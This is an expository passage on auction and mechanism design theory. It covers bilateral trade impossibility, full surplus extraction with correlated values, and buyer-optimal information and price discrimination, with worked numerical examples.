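With several bidders, competition lowers the buyers' total surplus in many cases. Two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 get a total surplus of ⅓ in a second-price auction, but they would get ½ if the seller gave the object away by lottery. The lottery creates less welfare, ½ instead of ⅔, but the bidders don't have to pay. In this example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is to run the auction with probability 15/17 and the lottery otherwise. Each side gets 71 percent of its maximum surplus, and total welfare is 97 percent of the first-best level.

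Babaioff, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* that this solution preserves at least half of first-best welfare for any number of bidders whose values come from the same distribution. The guarantee rises to n/(n + 1) if the distribution is regular and its hazard rate, f(v)/(1 − F(v)), never increases with v. Such distributions have tails at least as long as the exponential's. A second-price auction with some reserve price, possibly zero, achieves the balance for these distributions.

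For distributions with shorter tails, the guarantee can fall to about half in large markets. In the paper's example, many bidders in a large crowd share the highest possible value, which is far above the average. An auction drives the price up to that value, so the bidders get almost no surplus. A free lottery gives them all the surplus, but the object usually goes to someone with a much lower value. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in effect uses the auction and the lottery about half the time each. John Nash's bargaining solution maximizes the product of everyone's expected surplus. Each bidder counts separately in this product, which gives the bidders so much weight that the seller almost always holds the lottery, and the share of welfare that remains tends to zero.

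### When both sides have private information

A buyer's rent cannot exceed the surplus from his own purchase if only the buyers have private information and the seller can give the object away. But when the seller's value is also private, both sides must receive a rent for reporting their values honestly, and the two rents together can exceed the gains from trade.

Suppose a seller's value c and a buyer's value v are independent and each spread evenly from 0 to 1. Efficient trade happens whenever v exceeds c, and creates an average gain of 1/6. A buyer with value v then gets the object with probability v, so by the rent formula he must receive at least v²/2, which averages 1/6. Likewise, a seller with value c sells with probability 1 − c and must receive at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Getting both to report their values honestly therefore requires average rents of at least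 1/3 in total, twice the average gain from trade.

One way to provide these rents is to charge the buyer c and pay the seller v whenever they trade. Neither can then influence their own price, so both report honestly, and each receives the whole gain v − c. The seller is paid v − c more than the buyer pays, so an outsider has to supply the difference, which averages 1/6.

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that this problem is general. Suppose the two values are independent, each has positive density throughout its own interval, and the intervals overlap. Then no mechanism can be incentive compatible, satisfy both participation constraints, always produce efficient trade, and do without an outside subsidy. By the revelation principle, this result applies to every form of bargaining between them.

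With only a few possible types, efficient trade is sometimes feasible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose value is 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is 0 or 3, all equally likely. A fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. The buyer with value 0 and the seller with value 4 never trade, so nobody can gain by imitating them and no rent is needed to keep traders honest. In the earlier case, where the seller's value was 0 or 80 and the buyer's 20 or 100, every type sometimes trades when trade is efficient. The gains from trade average 35, but a buyer with value 100 and a seller with value 0 must each receive 40. Each of those types occurs half the time, so total rents average 40, and no mediator could make trade efficient without a subsidy.

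Without a subsidy, the traders have to give up some of the gains from trade. In the evenly spread example, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best mechanism lets them trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least ¼. The average gain is then 9/64, or 84 percent of the first best, and all of it goes to the traders as rent. They can achieve this with a simple game in which each side names a price and, if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. In the equilibrium that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found, both sides shade their prices just enough to rule out trades that would gain less than ¼.

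For other distributions the loss can be larger, but *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (2026) shows that the best mechanism always achieves at least half of the first-best gains. That mechanism can be complicated. A simpler one picks the buyer or the seller at random to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It achieves 75 percent of the gains in the evenly spread example and at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, for any distribution, though in some cases it achieves less than 44 percent.

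The rents also depend on who owns the object at the start. In 1987, Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed that partners who each own part of an object can sometimes divide it efficiently without a subsidy. Suppose the two people in the evenly spread example own half each. Giving the whole object to the one who values it more still creates an average gain of 1/6. But a partner with value ½ is equally likely to buy or to sell, so he has no reason to overstate or understate his value and requires no rent. A partner with value v requires a rent of only (v − ½)²/2. Together, the two rents now average 1/12, half of the gains from trade.

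## Correlated values: side bets that take the rent back

The rent formula assumes that the buyers' values are independent. When they are correlated, a buyer can infer something about his rivals' values from his own, so two types who make the same report have different expectations about their rivals. The seller can use this difference to design a bet that is fair to an honest buyer but unfavorable to a liar. Myerson showed with an example that such bets can take back the whole rent.

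### Myerson's example

Each of two bidders values an object at either 10 or 100. Both values are 10 with probability ⅓, both are 100 with probability ⅓, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 1/6. A bidder therefore believes his rival has the same value with probability ⅔. The object is worthless to the seller, and the higher of the two values averages 70.

Suppose the seller gives the object to the bidder who reports the higher value, charges him that value, and tosses a coin if the reports are equal. An honest bidder with value 100 earns no surplus. If he reports 10 instead, he buys at 10 when his rival also reports 10 and he wins the toss, which happens with probability ⅓ × ½ = 1/6. He gains 90 when he buys, so he earns 15 on average by lying.

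Myerson's seller therefore makes any bidder who reports 10 accept a bet on his rival's report. The bidder pays 30 if the rival reports 100 and receives 15 if the rival reports 10.

| Bidder who reports 10 | Chance that the rival reports 10 | Average result of the bet | Average gain from the object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value 10 | ⅔ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True value 100 | ⅓ | −15 | 15 | 0 |

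An honest bidder breaks even on the bet on average, while a liar's expected loss on it exactly cancels his gain from lying. Both types have an expected rent of zero and the object always goes to a bidder with the highest value, so the seller earns the full 70 on average. She collects 100 when both values are 100 and 130 when only one is, and she pays out 20 when both are 10. If the values were independent, both types would assign the same probabilities to the rival's report, so a bet that was fair to one would be fair to the other.

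Myerson shows that a seller who can never pay the bidders earns at most 66⅔. She sells only to a bidder who reports 100, at a price of 100, and keeps the object if both report 10. She could instead use a smaller bet, giving the object away when both report 10 and charging 10 to a bidder who reports 10 when his rival reports 100. This would earn her only 60, because a bidder with value 100 could still gain 10 by reporting 10, and she would have to leave him that rent. The full-sized bets add only 3⅓ to her revenue in this example, because she can already avoid the rent by refusing to sell to bidders with value 10, and selling to them brings in little.

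Myerson also points out that this auction has a second equilibrium, in which both bidders always claim a value of 10. The seller then pays out 20 every time and gives the object away. He notes that other optimal mechanisms avoid this problem.

### Crémer and McLean's theorem

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in two papers, the second being *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988), that Myerson's example is typical. In this result, called full surplus extraction, the seller allocates efficiently and leaves every type an expected rent of zero.

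One version of their auction, as Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling*, starts with an ordinary second-price auction. The seller then charges each bidder a fee that depends only on what the others bid. In Myerson's example, a bidder with value 100 earns 30 on average from the second-price auction, because he gains 90 when his rival has value 10, and a bidder with value 10 earns nothing. The seller therefore needs a fee that averages 30 for the high type and 0 for the low type. If x is the fee when the rival bids 10 and y is the fee when he bids 100, this means

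⅔x + ⅓y = 0 and ⅓x + ⅔y = 30.

The solution is x = −30 and y = 60, so each bidder receives 30 if his rival bids 10 and pays 60 if his rival bids 100. His own bid doesn't affect his fee, so honest bidding is still his best strategy whatever his rival does. The second-price auction brings in 40 on average and the fees bring in another 30, for a total of 70 again.

In general, there is one equation for each of the bidder's types and one unknown for each combination of bids his rivals might make. If there are at least as many unknowns as equations, the system has a solution for almost any probabilities. It can have no solution when the equations are related in some special way. Independence is the extreme case, where the left-hand sides are all identical, so no fee can match rents that differ across types. Even a tiny amount of correlation usually makes the equations solvable.

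A weaker condition is enough if the seller lets bidders choose between several fees. She can then extract the rents, whatever they are, as long as no type's beliefs about the other bidders are a weighted average of other types' beliefs. *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2019) gives a short proof. If a type's beliefs are not such an average, some bet breaks even on average for him but loses money on average for every other type. The seller offers this type a fee equal to his rent plus a large multiple of the bet, so on average he pays exactly his rent. Any other type who chose that fee would lose more on the bet than he could save. The seller does this for every type, so each picks his own fee and keeps none of his rent.

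Albert, Conitzer and Stone (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Unknown Correlated Distributions*, give an example that shows what can happen when the condition fails. A single buyer values an object at 1, 2.5 or 3, all equally likely. After he reports, the seller sees a signal that is either high or low, and the three types expect it to be high with probability ¼, ½ and ¾. The middle type's beliefs are the average of the other two. The seller can still take everything by offering two ways to pay:

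- pay 5.5 if the signal is high and receive 0.5 if it is low, or
- pay 3.5 if the signal is high and 1.5 if it is low.

In expectation, the first payment rule costs the lowest type $1 and the second costs the highest type $3. Either rule costs the middle type $2.50, and nobody can do better by switching. If the middle type's value were $1.50 instead, any rule that cost him $1.50 in expectation would have expected costs to the other two types that also averaged $1.50. Their values average $2, so at least one of them would profit from using it.

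In 1992, McAfee and Philip Reny extended the theorem to infinitely many types and to almost any setting in which private information earns a rent, including bargaining and regulation. They treated the bets as an entry fee for whatever game the agents were about to play. Under a similar condition on beliefs, the designer can use a finite menu of fees to bring every type's surplus as close to zero as she likes. Lopomo and colleagues show that she can't always reduce it to exactly zero. With infinitely many types, every bet that is fair to one type may also be fair or favorable to some other type, even when the first type's beliefs are not an average of other types' beliefs.

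McAfee and Reny wrote that these results "cast doubt on the value of the current mechanism design paradigm". Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, quotes Crémer as saying that he would not use one of these auctions to sell something himself, and that the puzzle is to understand why.

### The size of the bets

In Myerson's example, a bidder who values the object at 10 may have to pay 30 without getting it. The side bets must be larger when the correlation is weaker, because high-value and low-value bidders then differ less in their beliefs about the other bidder's value. We can see this by changing the probability that the two bidders share a value, while keeping each bidder equally likely to have either value.

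| Chance that the rival shares a bidder's value | He receives if the rival reports 10 | He pays if the rival reports 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 5.06 |
| ⅔ | 15 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 36 | 54 |
| 0.51 | 540 | 562 |
| 0.501 | 5,603 | 5,625 |

If a bidder can't pay more than 10, this bet works only when the chance is at least 83 percent or so.

If the bets can be any size, even a slight correlation between values also makes revenue jump. Suppose the low value is 60 instead of 10. With independent values, the seller's best auction earns 80 and leaves the bidders 10 of the 90 in welfare. If the chance that the bidders have the same value rises from 0.5 to 0.501, she can take almost 90, but only with bets of about 2,500 on an object worth at most 100.

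Robert (1991), in *Continuity in auction design*, showed that this jump disappears if bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability, which caps their losses. Revenue and welfare then change smoothly with the distribution of values. Bidders generally earn rents when values are independent, so they must also earn rents when values are nearly independent. A risk-averse bidder accepts a bet only if the seller compensates him for the risk, and for huge bets this would cost her more than the rent she is trying to save.

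A stricter rule requires that no bidder end up worse off than if he had stayed out, whatever the others report. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) notes that full extraction is impossible in general under this rule. In Myerson's example, the seller's maximum is again 66⅔. A bidder who reports 10 can no longer lose money on a bet, so serving low types would add 3⅓ in welfare but cost 15 in rent. The seller can still benefit from the correlation by using one bidder's report to set the other's price. Fu and colleagues describe an auction by Amir Ronen that offers the object only to the highest bidder, at the best price given the others' bids. It always earns at least half of what any auction could under this rule, and in Myerson's example it earns the full 66⅔.

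Collusion has a similar effect. *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman, 2004) reports that Laffont and Martimort found the same smooth change for risk-neutral bidders who can collude. If two bidders with value 100 both agreed to report 10 in Myerson's auction, they would share 20 in cash and an object worth 100.

Crémer did not think that large bets fully explained why nobody uses these auctions. He pointed out that sellers still use ordinary auctions when values are highly correlated, as they often are. The first row of the table supports him, because a low bidder never has to pay much more than 5 when the bidders share a value nine times out of ten.

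### When beliefs and values come apart

In Myerson's example, a seller can infer a bidder's beliefs about his rival from the bidder's value, and the value from those beliefs. Amarante and Neeman each show what happens when one of these inferences fails.

Amarante studies bidders who have the same value but different beliefs. Two people might both value a painting at 80, but only one has heard that the other bidders are keen. In the general version of Crémer and McLean's auction, each bidder submits a bid and chooses a bet, so these two would choose different bets. But in most real auctions, payments depend on the bids alone. The two would then bid the same amount and face the same bet, although the seller needs a different one for each. Amarante proves that with this restriction, full extraction is no longer possible in almost every case.

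This explains why familiar auctions don't extract the whole surplus, but not why sellers don't add a menu of bets to them. Amarante suggests that a seller may not understand the bidders' information well enough to write the menu.

Neeman considers the opposite case, in which bidders have the same beliefs but different values. Suppose we add a third type to Myerson's example, who values the object at 10 but has the same beliefs about his rival as a bidder with value 100. Any bet costs these two types the same on average. If the new type gets the object with probability Q, a bidder with value 100 can imitate him and keep at least 90Q more than he does, just as in the independent case. Heifetz and Neeman prove in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (2006) that a seller can extract the full surplus only if a bidder's beliefs reveal his value, except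 perhaps for types with probability zero.

Neeman's example is a public good, such as a bridge. Each of two people is equally likely to value it at 0 or 1, and it costs between ⅔ and 1 to build. They should build it if at least one of them wants it. When their values are independent, no voluntary scheme always leads to the right decision, because each person has a reason to claim that he doesn't want the bridge and let the other pay. If each believes that the other shares his value with probability ⅔, side bets can get both to report their values truthfully and leave them no surplus.

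Neeman then adds people who don't want the bridge but have the same beliefs as those who do. The bets still get everyone to reveal their beliefs for free. But if both people reveal the beliefs typical of those who want the bridge, each might still not want it, independently of the other, so the free-riding problem returns. In a more general version, the probability that they build the bridge falls to zero as the group grows. In the two-person case, the loss is small if people of the added type are rare.

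Extraction can also fail if some bidders know more than others. Suppose one bidder knows that a painting is genuine, another knows that it is a copy, and a third has no idea. The third bidder's beliefs about his rivals are then a weighted average of the first two bidders' beliefs, which violates Crémer and McLean's condition. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) connects this point to a 2017 result by Bruno Strulovici, who showed that sellers can't extract the full surplus from bidders whose signals differ in how informative they are.

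### Is full extraction typical?

Crémer and McLean's claim that full extraction works for almost every distribution takes the number of types as fixed. Heifetz and Neeman argue that this is a poor way to judge how common full extraction is. A seller who is unsure which of two models describes her bidders should use a mixture of the two, which contains the types from both. If either model has two types with the same beliefs but different values, the mixture has them too, and they prevent full extraction. Heifetz and Neeman conclude that in any family of models that includes all such mixtures and at least one model with this problem, the models that allow full extraction are a negligible minority.

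Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, describe work by Paulo Barelli and by Yi-Chun Chen and Siyang Xiong, who reached the opposite conclusion, that full extraction is typical, using a different definition of "typical" based on which models are close to each other. Heifetz and Neeman note that any given model has models arbitrarily close to it that allow full extraction and others that don't.

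This dispute matters less to a seller than it may seem, because it is about whether the rent is exactly zero. A model counts as a failure of full extraction if one bidder in a million has misleading beliefs, even if the seller can take nearly all the surplus.

### When the seller doesn't know the bidders' beliefs

A more practical difficulty is that the seller has to know the bidders' beliefs to design a fair bet. Suppose the seller in Myerson's example knows only that each bidder puts the chance of a shared value somewhere between 0.6 and 0.73. To be sure that every honest low bidder accepts the bet and every high bidder tells the truth, she has to use the bet for 0.6, which pays 36 if the values match and costs 54 if they differ. If the true chance is ⅔, a low bidder gains 6 on average from this bet, so the rent now goes to the low type. The seller earns 64, less than the 66⅔ she would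 get by refusing to sell below 100.

Lopomo and colleagues study the general problem, using a model in which the seller knows a set of possible beliefs for each type and her contracts must work for every belief in the set. They count extraction as full if a type keeps nothing under the least favorable of his possible beliefs, so he may still keep something under his actual beliefs. Full extraction in this sense remains possible with a little uncertainty about beliefs but not with a lot, and it is neither typical nor exceptional under either way of counting models. If the sets of beliefs overlap enough, the seller can do no better than offer everyone a single contract. Under further conditions, the best single contract is a fixed payment with no bet.

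*Incentive Compatibility and Belief Restrictions* (Ollár and Penta, 2025) considers a designer who knows only some features of people's beliefs. In one example, a government spends K(θ₁ + θ₂) on reducing pollution, where K is a fixed number. Each of two people privately knows his own θ, which lies between 0 and 1, and each unit of spending is worth θ₁ to the first person. The government knows only that each person expects the other's θ to average half his own. Under the cheapest scheme that ensures honesty, the first person pays 2Kθ₁θ₂. On average, this is two thirds of what the spending is worth to him, so he keeps a third.

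If the government also knew that each person believes the other's θ is evenly spread between zero and his own, it could extract the full surplus. When it knows just the average, it can predict a bet's expected cost only if the payment is linear in the other person's report. Knowing the exact distribution lets it use bets of any shape. Ollár and Penta find that rents generally shrink as the designer learns more about beliefs, but some usually remain until she knows them exactly.

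The seller might try to learn the distribution from past data. Fu and colleagues suppose that she has a finite list of candidate distributions, each of which would allow full extraction if she knew it was the true one. Using the data to guess the right candidate and then running the auction designed for it can fail badly. They show this with two distributions that are almost impossible to tell apart, even though no single auction does well under both. They instead make each bidder's fee depend on the sampled data as well as on his rivals' bids. The bidders know the true distribution, so the fee can also serve as a bet on the sample, and the seller never has to work out which candidate is correct. If none of the candidates is a linear combination of the others, a single sample is enough for full extraction.

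Albert and colleagues show that this depends on the list being finite. If the list is infinite and its distributions get closer and closer to independence, then under a mild condition no finite number of samples lets the seller guarantee more than a negligible amount above what she could earn with independent values. But if the true distribution allows full extraction, an auction exists that earns nearly the full surplus for every distribution sufficiently close to it. *Learning Optimal Auctions with Correlated Valuations from Samples* (2021) also finds that the best auctions for correlated values are sensitive to the details of the distribution, and hard to learn unless it is well behaved. But in the simulations in *Mechanism Design for Correlated Valuations*, auctions that exploit correlation did significantly better than traditional ones when there were enough samples.

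### Extraction with independent signals

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) show in *Private Private Information in Second-Price Auction* that a seller who controls what bidders learn about their own values can take their rents even when the bidders' information is independent. She runs an ordinary second-price auction with no side bets, and each bidder's signal must reveal nothing about the other bidders' signals. She can always choose signals that give her the entire welfare in some equilibrium. She can also get as close as she likes to this in an equilibrium where every bidder has a unique best bid.

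For example, suppose an object is worth 100 to one of two bidders and nothing to the other, and neither knows which he is. If the seller told them which, they would bid 100 and 0, and she would earn nothing. If she told them nothing, each would bid 50. Instead, she draws two random numbers between 99 and 100 and gives the larger one to the bidder who values the object. Since each bidder is equally likely to be the one who values it, neither learns anything about the other's number from his own. Each bids his number, so the winner pays at least 99 for an object worth 100 to him. Bidding more would only make a bidder win when the object is worthless to him, and bidding less would only make him lose when it is worth 100.

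The rent formula doesn't guarantee these bidders any rent, because it assumes each bidder knows his own value. Here a bidder learns what the object is worth to him only by comparing his number with his rival's.

### How much of the rent survives

Crémer and McLean thought their own result was unrealistic. But they also warned, in a passage Ollár and Penta quote, that the independence assumption "should be used only with great caution", since it is unrealistic too and small departures from it can change the results completely. The theorem shows that private information does not always earn a rent. A buyer can lose his whole rent if his beliefs about other people reveal his value, and the seller knows those beliefs and can impose large enough bets.

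If beliefs reveal only part of what the buyer knows, the seller can use bets to learn that part for free, and then faces Myerson's original problem for the rest. For example, suppose a single buyer's value is evenly spread from 0 to 100, and his beliefs about some signal reveal only whether it is above or below 50. With unlimited bets, the seller can charge him 50 if his value is in the upper half and 25 if it is in the lower half.

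| What the buyer's beliefs reveal | Revenue | Rent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Which half of the range his value is in | 31.3 | 15.6 | 3.1 |
| Which tenth of the range his value is in | 45.3 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| His exact value | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, a little correlation benefits both the buyer and the seller, because the seller no longer turns away every buyer with a value below 50. The buyer's rent falls below its original level only when his beliefs reveal his value more precisely.

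## What the buyer knows, and when he learns it

In Myerson's model, the buyer knows his own value before the sale begins. A real buyer often has only an estimate, from reading a few reviews or walking around a house for half an hour. A risk-neutral buyer acts on his estimate, so Myerson's analysis still applies if F is the distribution of his estimates instead of his values. Anyone who can choose what the buyer learns can therefore change both F and the buyer's rent.

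Suppose again that values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A buyer who knows his value exactly faces a price of ½ and keeps ⅛ on average. A buyer who knows only this distribution estimates his value at ½, and the seller charges him ½, so he keeps nothing on average. But more information doesn't always mean more rent. If the buyer learns only whether his value is above or below 0.618, his estimate is either 0.809 or 0.309. The seller can charge 0.309 and always sell, or charge 0.809 and sell with probability 0.382. She earns 0.309 on average either way. If she chooses the lower price, the buyer keeps 0.191 on average, about 50% more than when he knows his value exactly.

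### A buyer who chooses what to learn

Roesler and Szentes (2017), in *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, found the best signal for the buyer. In their model, he can choose any signal about his value at no cost. The seller knows which signal he chose but not what he learned from it, then names a price. With evenly spread values, the best signal brings the price down to about 0.204. The buyer always buys, so the seller earns about 0.204 instead of the ¼ she would earn from a fully informed buyer, and the buyer keeps about 0.296.

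To find this signal, we start with any signal and let π be what the seller earns at her best price. Since no price earns her more than π, the buyer's estimate is at least s with probability at most π/s. We then replace the signal with one that reaches this limit for every s from π up to a cap B, chosen to keep the average estimate the same. The new estimates follow the equal-revenue distribution, with the top cut off at B. They are less spread out than the original ones, so the buyer can produce them by ignoring some of what the original signal told him.

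The seller still earns π, but can now do so by charging π and selling every time. The buyer gets the rest of the surplus, which is his average value less π. He therefore does at least as well as before, and strictly better if the original price sometimes prevented a sale. So the best signal for the buyer is the one with the lowest possible π.

He can't push π all the way to zero, because his estimates can't be more spread out than his actual values. With evenly spread values, this requires

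x − π − π ln(x/π) ≤ x²/2 for every x between π and B.

The smallest π that satisfies this is about 0.2037, and the condition then holds with equality at x ≈ 0.715. The cap B is about 0.87, and the buyer's estimate equals it with probability 0.23.

Virtual values also show why the low price is possible. For these estimates, (1 − F(s))/f(s) equals s, so the virtual value is zero everywhere below the cap, and the seller has no reason to exclude any buyer.

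The buyer buys at 0.204 whatever signal he receives, and about a fifth of the time the object turns out to be worth less to him than he paid. His information helps him only by changing the demand the seller thinks she faces.

Roesler and Szentes also show that some signal can produce a given division of the surplus exactly when the seller gets at least 0.204, the buyer gets at least zero, and together they get at most ½. The signal that is best for the buyer leaves the seller with her minimum of 0.204. For any revenue π between 0.204 and ½, some signal makes the seller indifferent among all prices from π to some cap, and the buyer's share depends on which of those prices she picks.

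### Two threats to the low price

The first threat is that the seller may not see what the buyer has studied. If she charged 0.204 regardless of what he studied, he would want to learn only whether his value was below 0.204, to avoid overpaying, and would drop the signal that made 0.204 worth charging.

Ravid, Roesler and Szentes (2021), in *Learning Before Trading*, study a buyer who learns in secret and pays a small cost for information. As this cost shrinks to zero, his estimates approach the same distribution as before, but the price approaches 0.715 instead of 0.204. At 0.715 he has no reason to learn more, because he already knows from the signal whether his value is above the price. He keeps only about 0.04, less than a third of what he would keep if he knew his value. The seller also does worse than with an informed buyer, earning 0.204 instead of ¼. Ravid and colleagues conclude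 that a buyer can be much better off having information than having cheap access to it.

The second threat is that the seller may see what the buyer studied but disagree with him about what he probably learned. The buyer's best design makes her indifferent among all prices from 0.204 to 0.87. If she thinks the top estimate is even slightly more likely than he does, she strictly prefers to charge 0.87, and his rent disappears.

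Libgober (2026), in *Disagreeing About What the Buyer Might Learn*, lets the seller hold any belief within relative entropy η of the buyer's, where relative entropy is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The buyer wants the signal that does best for him under the worst of these beliefs. To keep the price at r, he must make high estimates rare enough that the seller expects no higher price p to do better, even under the belief most favorable to p. He therefore makes every estimate above r less likely than in the original design and puts an extra probability of 1 − e^(−η) on the lowest estimate.

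With this protection, the object still always sells, but at a higher price than without disagreement. For small disagreements, the price increase is proportional to the square root of η, so a disagreement four times as large costs the buyer twice as much. Even a slight disagreement therefore costs him a noticeable amount, but not his whole rent, which he could lose under the original design.

### When the seller gets the information

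Now suppose the buyer knows his value and the seller learns something about him, such as his age or what he bought last year. She can then divide buyers into segments and charge each segment a different price. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, asked what this could do to both sides' surplus if the seller could receive any information at all. They found only three limits:

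- buyers get at least zero,
- the seller gets at least what she would earn from a single price, and
- the two together get at most first-best welfare.

On a graph of the two sides' surplus, these limits form a triangle, and for each point in it there is a way of dividing the buyers that produces that outcome.

The earlier example, in which the object is worth 3 or 4 to a buyer, shows how. There the seller is indifferent between the two prices if three quarters of buyers have the high value. Suppose that 90 percent do. With a single price, she charges 4, earns 3.6 per buyer on average, and leaves the buyers no surplus. Now suppose that all the low-value buyers and a third of the high-value buyers form one segment. Three quarters of this segment have the high value, so the seller is willing to charge 3 there. She charges 4 to everyone else. She still earns 3.6 per buyer, but every buyer now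 gets the object, and buyers keep an average surplus of 0.3.

The same method can also hurt buyers. If only half of them have the high value, the seller's best single price is 3, which earns her 3 and leaves the buyers 0.5. Now suppose that one segment contains all the high-value buyers and a third of the low-value ones. Three quarters of this segment again have the high value, so the seller is willing to charge 4 there. She charges the remaining low-value buyers 3. She still earns 3, but the buyers keep nothing. Their 0.5 is lost because the low-value buyers in the segment charged 4 no longer get the object.

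With more than two values, Bergemann and colleagues build the segments that are best for buyers one at a time. The first contains everyone with the lowest value and just enough of the others to make the seller indifferent between charging the lowest value and charging her original single price. The next is built the same way from the remaining buyers, starting with everyone who has the second-lowest value, and so on up to the original price. They also show that a single set of segments can produce the best outcome for buyers, the worst one, or the same outcome as the single price. In each segment the seller is indifferent between charging any of the values present, so the outcome depends on whether she charges the lowest value, the highest value or the original price.

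*The Limits of Price Discrimination* also claims that one segment per price is always enough. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, gives counterexamples. If the seller tosses a coin between two prices in the same segment, splitting that segment by price gives two segments with the same mix of values, which the original definition treats as one. The counterexamples don't change the triangle. Even with one segment per price, every point in it remains attainable unless the seller is indifferent among all possible values as prices in the market as a whole.

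To create the segments that help buyers, a benevolent company with data on everyone's value would have to put some buyers with value 4 in the cheap segment and others in the expensive one. Buyers who expected this would have a reason to hide their values from the company, just as they hide them from the seller.

The table compares the main cases for a value spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| What the buyer knows | What the seller knows | Price | Revenue | Rent | Loss |
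|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing more | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether his value is above 0.618 | Which signal he has | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.191 | 0 |
| The best signal for him | Which signal he has | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.296 | 0 |
| Nearly the same signal, learned in secret at a tiny cost | Nothing more | 0.715 | 0.204 | 0.041 | 0.256 |
| His value | Nothing more | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
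| His value | His segment, chosen to help buyers | Varies, at most 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| His value | His value | His value | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Giving the seller more information never lowers her revenue below ¼, because she can ignore it. Changing the buyer's information can reduce her revenue below ¼, because it changes the demand she has to respond to.

### When the seller decides what the buyer learns

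A seller who controls the buyer's information wants him to know as little as possible. If she has a single object that is worthless to her, she tells him nothing, charges his average value and captures all the expected gains from trade. In the previous section, a seller in a second-price auction did much the same with several bidders by carefully choosing the signals they received.

If the seller offers different qualities, keeping buyers ignorant reduces total surplus, because they can't pick the quality that suits them. In the earlier two-type example, a unit of quality was worth 3 or 4 to the buyer, and the seller earned 5 on average from the best menu for informed buyers. A buyer who doesn't know his type values a unit at 3.5, so the seller can offer him quality 3.5 for 12.25 and earn 6.125, close to the first best of 6.25.

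When tastes vary more, the seller can profit from telling buyers something about their values. *Learning to Price with Persuasion* (Balcan, Pagare and Singh, 2026) restates a result by Bergemann, Heumann and Morris about a seller who designs both the menu and the signal. She does best to tell each buyer only which of a few ranges his value falls in, and to offer one item for each range. She never needs more items than the ratio of the highest quality she can make to the lowest, so a seller whose qualities run from 1 to 4 needs at most four. Mussa and Rosen's seller, whose buyers already know their values, may need infinitely many.

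Cai, Li and Wu (2025), in *Multi-Dimensional Screening with Endogenous Information Disclosure*, study a seller with several different products and a buyer who wants only one of them, as on a hotel booking site. The buyer initially knows nothing about his values, and the seller can't make prices depend on what she tells him. She wants him to know which hotel he prefers, but not how much he prefers it. However, telling him which one he prefers can also reveal how much. If people who prefer the luxury hotel also tend to value every hotel highly, a buyer who learns that he prefers it also learns that his values are likely to be high.

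Cai and colleagues give an example with two products, A and B, and three types of buyer:

| Share of buyers | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 5 |
| 40% | 6 | 5 |
| 40% | 0 | 3 |

If the seller tells buyers nothing, she earns at most 4.4, by selling everyone A at its average value. If she gives everyone his favorite product, she also earns at most 4.4. But she can earn 5 by telling buyers only whether they are in the first group. The other two groups then value B at 4 on average, so she sells it to them at 4, and she sells A to the first group at 9. Buyers in the second group get B, though they value A by 1 more. Buyers in the first group each keep a rent of 1, because they would buy B instead if A were priced any higher. So even a seller who controls everything the buyer learns may choose to leave some rent.

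With the right signal, a seller can always earn at least half of first-best welfare by charging a single price for all products, regardless of how many there are or how their values are related. To prove this, let p be the highest price at which some signal guarantees a sale to everyone. Buyers whose favorite product is worth more than p contribute at most p to average welfare. If they contributed more, the seller could pool them with the remaining buyers and still sell to everyone at a higher price. The remaining buyers also contribute at most p, because none of them values any product at more than p. Welfare is therefore at most 2p, and the seller earns p.

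No better guarantee is possible with one price. Suppose product A is worth 100 to one buyer in a hundred and nothing to the rest, while B is worth 1 to everyone. First-best welfare averages 1.99 per buyer. A single price of 1 or less earns at most 1 per buyer. At any higher price only A can sell, and since A is worth 1 on average, that also earns at most 1. With separate prices of 100 for A and 1 for B, the seller earns the full 1.99.

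Cai and colleagues show that two prices guarantee at least three fifths of first-best welfare. With only two products, a separate price for each and the right signal earn as much as any mechanism could, but with three or more, lotteries can earn more. All these guarantees assume the buyer has no information of his own, though the guarantee for a single price weakens only gradually as he learns more from other sources.

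### Signing before the value is known

A seller can get much the same result without controlling information by signing the contract before the buyer learns his value. Suppose the buyer knows only that his value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The seller charges an entry fee of ½ for the right to take the object later at a price of 0. That right is worth ½ to him on average, so he is just willing to pay the fee. He then takes the object whatever its value turns out to be, and the seller gets all the expected surplus.

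If the object is worth ½ to the seller, she sets the later price at ½ and the fee at ⅛. The buyer then buys the object only when he values it more than she does, and the fee equals his expected gain. In both versions he may get a surplus after he learns his value, but he has paid its expected value in advance.

This works only if the contract still binds the buyer after he learns his value. In the first version, a buyer whose value turns out to be 0.2 loses 0.3 and would want a refund. If he can leave and recover his fee after learning his value, the participation constraint applies to each value separately, as it does in Myerson's model, and he again earns an average rent of ⅛.

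### Airline tickets and refunds

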